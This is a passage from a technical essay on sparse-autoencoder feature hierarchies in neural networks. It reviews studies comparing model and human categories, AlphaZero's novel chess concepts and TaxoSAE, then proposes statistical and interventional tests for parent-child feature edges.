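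Unlike human taxonomies, trees from language models mix topics with word forms. In one tree from Luo and colleagues, a feature for science, technology and research has a child for scientific disciplines, which has two children, one for the words "science" and "scientists" and one for names of disciplines such as biology and physics. In another tree, a branch for longer periods of time divides into adverbs and units such as "week". WordNet stores nouns and adverbs separately, so none of its branches could contain both. Luo and colleagues warn that their labels simplify what the features respond to and that counterexamples may exist.

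Grandien and colleagues found angels beneath a feature for birds in CLIP, probably because both have wings and feathers. The same tree divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. Zoologists wouldn't classify animals this way, but the connections are easy to see. These examples, like the branches that mix topics with word forms, arrange familiar concepts in unusual ways. They are individual cases, so they don't show how common such arrangements are.

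### The search for documented cases

A literature search found no published feature tree that recurs across training runs but that people do not share. The closest evidence comes from psychology and chess.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how more than 40 language models group items with human categories from classic experiments. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. They grouped each model's vectors for the items by k-means, with as many groups as the human data had. They measured agreement by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.45 for their input vectors and about 0.55 at their best layers.

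Agreement on typicality was much weaker. Most models' correlations with the human ratings were below 0.2. People consider robins more typical birds than bats, for example, but the models' vectors captured little of this grading.

Evidence of a non-human category structure requires models to agree with one another as well as differ from people, because noise alone would also lower their agreement with people. If typicality rankings from two model families correlated at 0.7 with each other but only 0.2 with people's, both families would share an ordering that people lack. Fixing the number of groups also prevents the method from finding that a model divides the items into more or fewer categories than people do.

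Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their efficiency score is better for categories whose members have similar vectors in the model. The model's clusters come from k-means, which minimises the spread of vectors within each cluster, so they have an advantage over human categories on this score. The result is therefore weak evidence that models organise concepts differently from people.

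*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) examined narrow categories in Italian, such as kinds of drinking glass. The models' examples differed from those that came most readily to people. The study also tested whether models assigned a higher probability to a sentence such as "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" than to the same sentence about a shot glass. The models were less likely to favour the typical item in categories for which people had named more examples. These results show that models and people behave differently at the lower levels of a hierarchy, but they don't identify the internal features that produce the difference.

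The best evidence for concepts that people lacked comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself rather than from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in its network that explained its plans. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in the network's representation of AlphaZero's games but not in its representation of human games. The concept also had to help another AI agent, which had no prior knowledge of it, in a chess task.

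Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its play in other examples. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break traditional principles.

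The study shows that a network can hold useful knowledge that experts lacked but could learn. These concepts cannot have come from human text, because AlphaZero was not trained on any. But neither filter tests whether the same concept would appear if AlphaZero were retrained from a new seed. Schut and colleagues also studied concepts individually, so it is unknown whether the concepts form a hierarchy. Training several self-play networks and comparing their feature trees would be a good first way to search for an unfamiliar hierarchy.

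### Why unfamiliar branches are easy to lose

Automatic labelling describes every feature in human words. If a parent feature fires on recipes, chess openings and wedding vows, and a language model labels it "instructions", its edge to a wedding vows feature looks like a mistake, although the network may group all three as sequences with a fixed order. Luo and colleagues asked a language model whether examples from a parent and a child showed a valid conceptual relation. This is a reasonable test of readable trees, but using it as a filter would tend to remove the edges needed to find unfamiliar hierarchies. Grandien and colleagues require every node to be understandable to humans, which would exclude an unfamiliar parent by definition.

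A plausible label is also weak evidence that the network learned anything, because features of random networks can get plausible labels too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the highlighted words in new examples had activated the feature. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was narrower for the larger Pythia models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

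The random networks' features tended to fire on one word or a few, which makes an accurate label easy to write. The paper measured this concentration by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "because" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to 100 different tokens has an entropy of 4.6. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. Entropy is not a direct measure of abstraction, but it can flag edges between single-word features without using labels. Recurrence across seeds is another useful control, since it collapsed for a random network.

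Recurrence tests can also discard real branches that are rare. If an unfamiliar parent feature fired on 180 images and each of its twelve children fired on 15, Grandien and colleagues' minimum of 20 images per feature would remove every child.

Using the same recurrence threshold for every edge makes the problem worse. In the invented example, an edge that returned 80% of the time would pass the four-out-of-five rule 74% of the time, while a rarer edge that returned 40% of the time would pass only 9% of the time. But if a frequency-matched baseline gave the rarer edge a 0.1% chance of returning in each run, two returns in five runs would already be strong evidence. Requiring only two would let that edge pass 66% of the time, while a chance edge would pass about once in 100,000 trials. Each edge's threshold should depend on its baseline.

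Models trained on human text may contain few unfamiliar hierarchies, because the text already contains human categories and word co-occurrence can be enough to reproduce them. In Shani and colleagues' study, the early word-vector methods word2vec and GloVe matched human category boundaries about as well as many modern language models. Models trained on chess positions or physical measurements may be better places to look, although people still decide what to record.

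### Supplying the taxonomy in advance

Some methods avoid the labelling problem by giving the SAE a human taxonomy to learn. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, use a stack of SAEs, one for each level of the taxonomy, and reserve a feature for every category. Training questions need a label only for the narrowest category, such as "cow". For the level above, the method adds up the probabilities $p_i$ that the SAE assigns to the members of each category $j$ and chooses

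$$\text{target} = \arg\max_j \sum_{i \in \text{members}(j)} p_i.$$

If "cow", "antelope" and "bat" together have the highest total, the SAE learns to activate "mammal".

The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small with one taxonomy of biographical relations and one of animals, each with 18 categories at the lowest level. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about the taxonomy to make sure it had learned the links. TaxoSAE identified the top-level category for 92.0% of questions about intermediate biographical relations, compared with 60.7% for the best alternative. Switching off a category's feature reduced accuracy on questions about that category to between 0% and 2%, while accuracy on other questions stayed between 91% and 100%.

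TaxoSAE also chose the right intermediate category for 63.9% of questions about 24 animals absent from its training, compared with 26.0% for features selected from unsupervised SAEs. But it chose correctly between the two top-level categories of the animal taxonomy only 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

These levels are readable, but the method does not discover them. The researcher supplies the edges, so they are the same in every run, and their recurrence is not evidence about the network. When Guo and colleagues removed the loss that trains the SAE on the taxonomy, performance fell to that of randomly chosen features. Each SAE also has 10,000 unsupervised features, which could represent unfamiliar concepts, but the taxonomy does not link them.

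TaxoSAE could still help test an unfamiliar tree that another method found. A researcher could supply that tree as the taxonomy and measure how well the SAE places inputs it has not seen. A shuffled tree would provide the baseline, since a supervised method can learn arbitrary groups from its training examples. If the SAE placed unseen inputs better with the original tree than with the shuffled one, that would suggest that the unfamiliar groups follow the network's own representation.

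### Testing an edge without labels

An edge should hold on data that played no part in drawing it. For a parent $p$ and child $c$, a researcher can calculate how much more often the child fires when the parent is active:

$$\frac{P(c \mid p)}{P(c)} = \frac{\text{coverage}(p,c)}{P(p)}.$$

Suppose the parent fires on 5% of texts, the child fires on 0.5%, and coverage is 0.95, meaning that the parent fires on 95% of the child's texts. The child then fires on 9.5% of the parent's texts, which is 19 times its overall rate. The parent's rate is also 19 times higher on the child's texts than overall, so this ratio cannot show which feature is the parent. Comparing 95% with 9.5% can, because the parent is the feature that fires on nearly all of the other's texts.

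Features on the same subject often fire together without being parent and child. The test therefore needs to compare the proposed parent with other features that fire equally often and respond to similar material. The new data should also come from a different source, because a pair can behave like parent and child in one language but not in another.

Showing that the network uses the parent requires an intervention, because prediction alone doesn't show this. The simplest intervention is to remove the parent's contribution from the activations and measure the effect on the network's output. Running the altered activations through the same SAE to see whether the child switches off would be misleading. If $z_p$ is the parent's activation, $d_p$ its direction and $e_c$ the child's encoder vector, the input to the child changes by $-z_p\, e_c^\top d_p$. The child may therefore switch off because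 the two vectors overlap, whatever the network does with them.

Removing a parent feature should affect the whole branch. For a parent with twelve children, the researcher would compare the damage on each child's inputs from removing the parent and from removing another equally active feature. If removing the parent does more damage for eleven of the children, the parent probably has a common role. If it does more damage for only one, the other edges may reflect only that the features fire together.

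Swapping one child feature for another tests the grouping more directly. In an example from Guo and colleagues, changing a T cell into a B cell leaves it a lymphocyte, while changing it into a neuron also changes its broader categories. Even when nobody can name the parent, replacing a child with its sibling should change the output less than replacing it with a feature from another branch. The directions of the two replacements must be equally similar to the original child's, or the test would only measure distance in activation space.

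To repeat these tests in another model, a researcher can find the features that fire on the same inputs as the parent and all its children, then make the same interventions. If an edge still predicts firing but the interventions don't change the second model's output, the edge may describe a regularity in the inputs that this model does not use. An effect that recurs is stronger evidence if the two models were trained on different data, since otherwise both may have learned the same quirk.

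Human experts can be tested last, as the grandmasters were with AlphaZero. They would study inputs that activate the parent feature, then predict whether it fires on new ones. Accurate predictions would mean that they had learned the grouping, even if no existing word describes it. Failure would not count against an edge that had passed the other tests, but researchers would then have a branch they could use but not explain.
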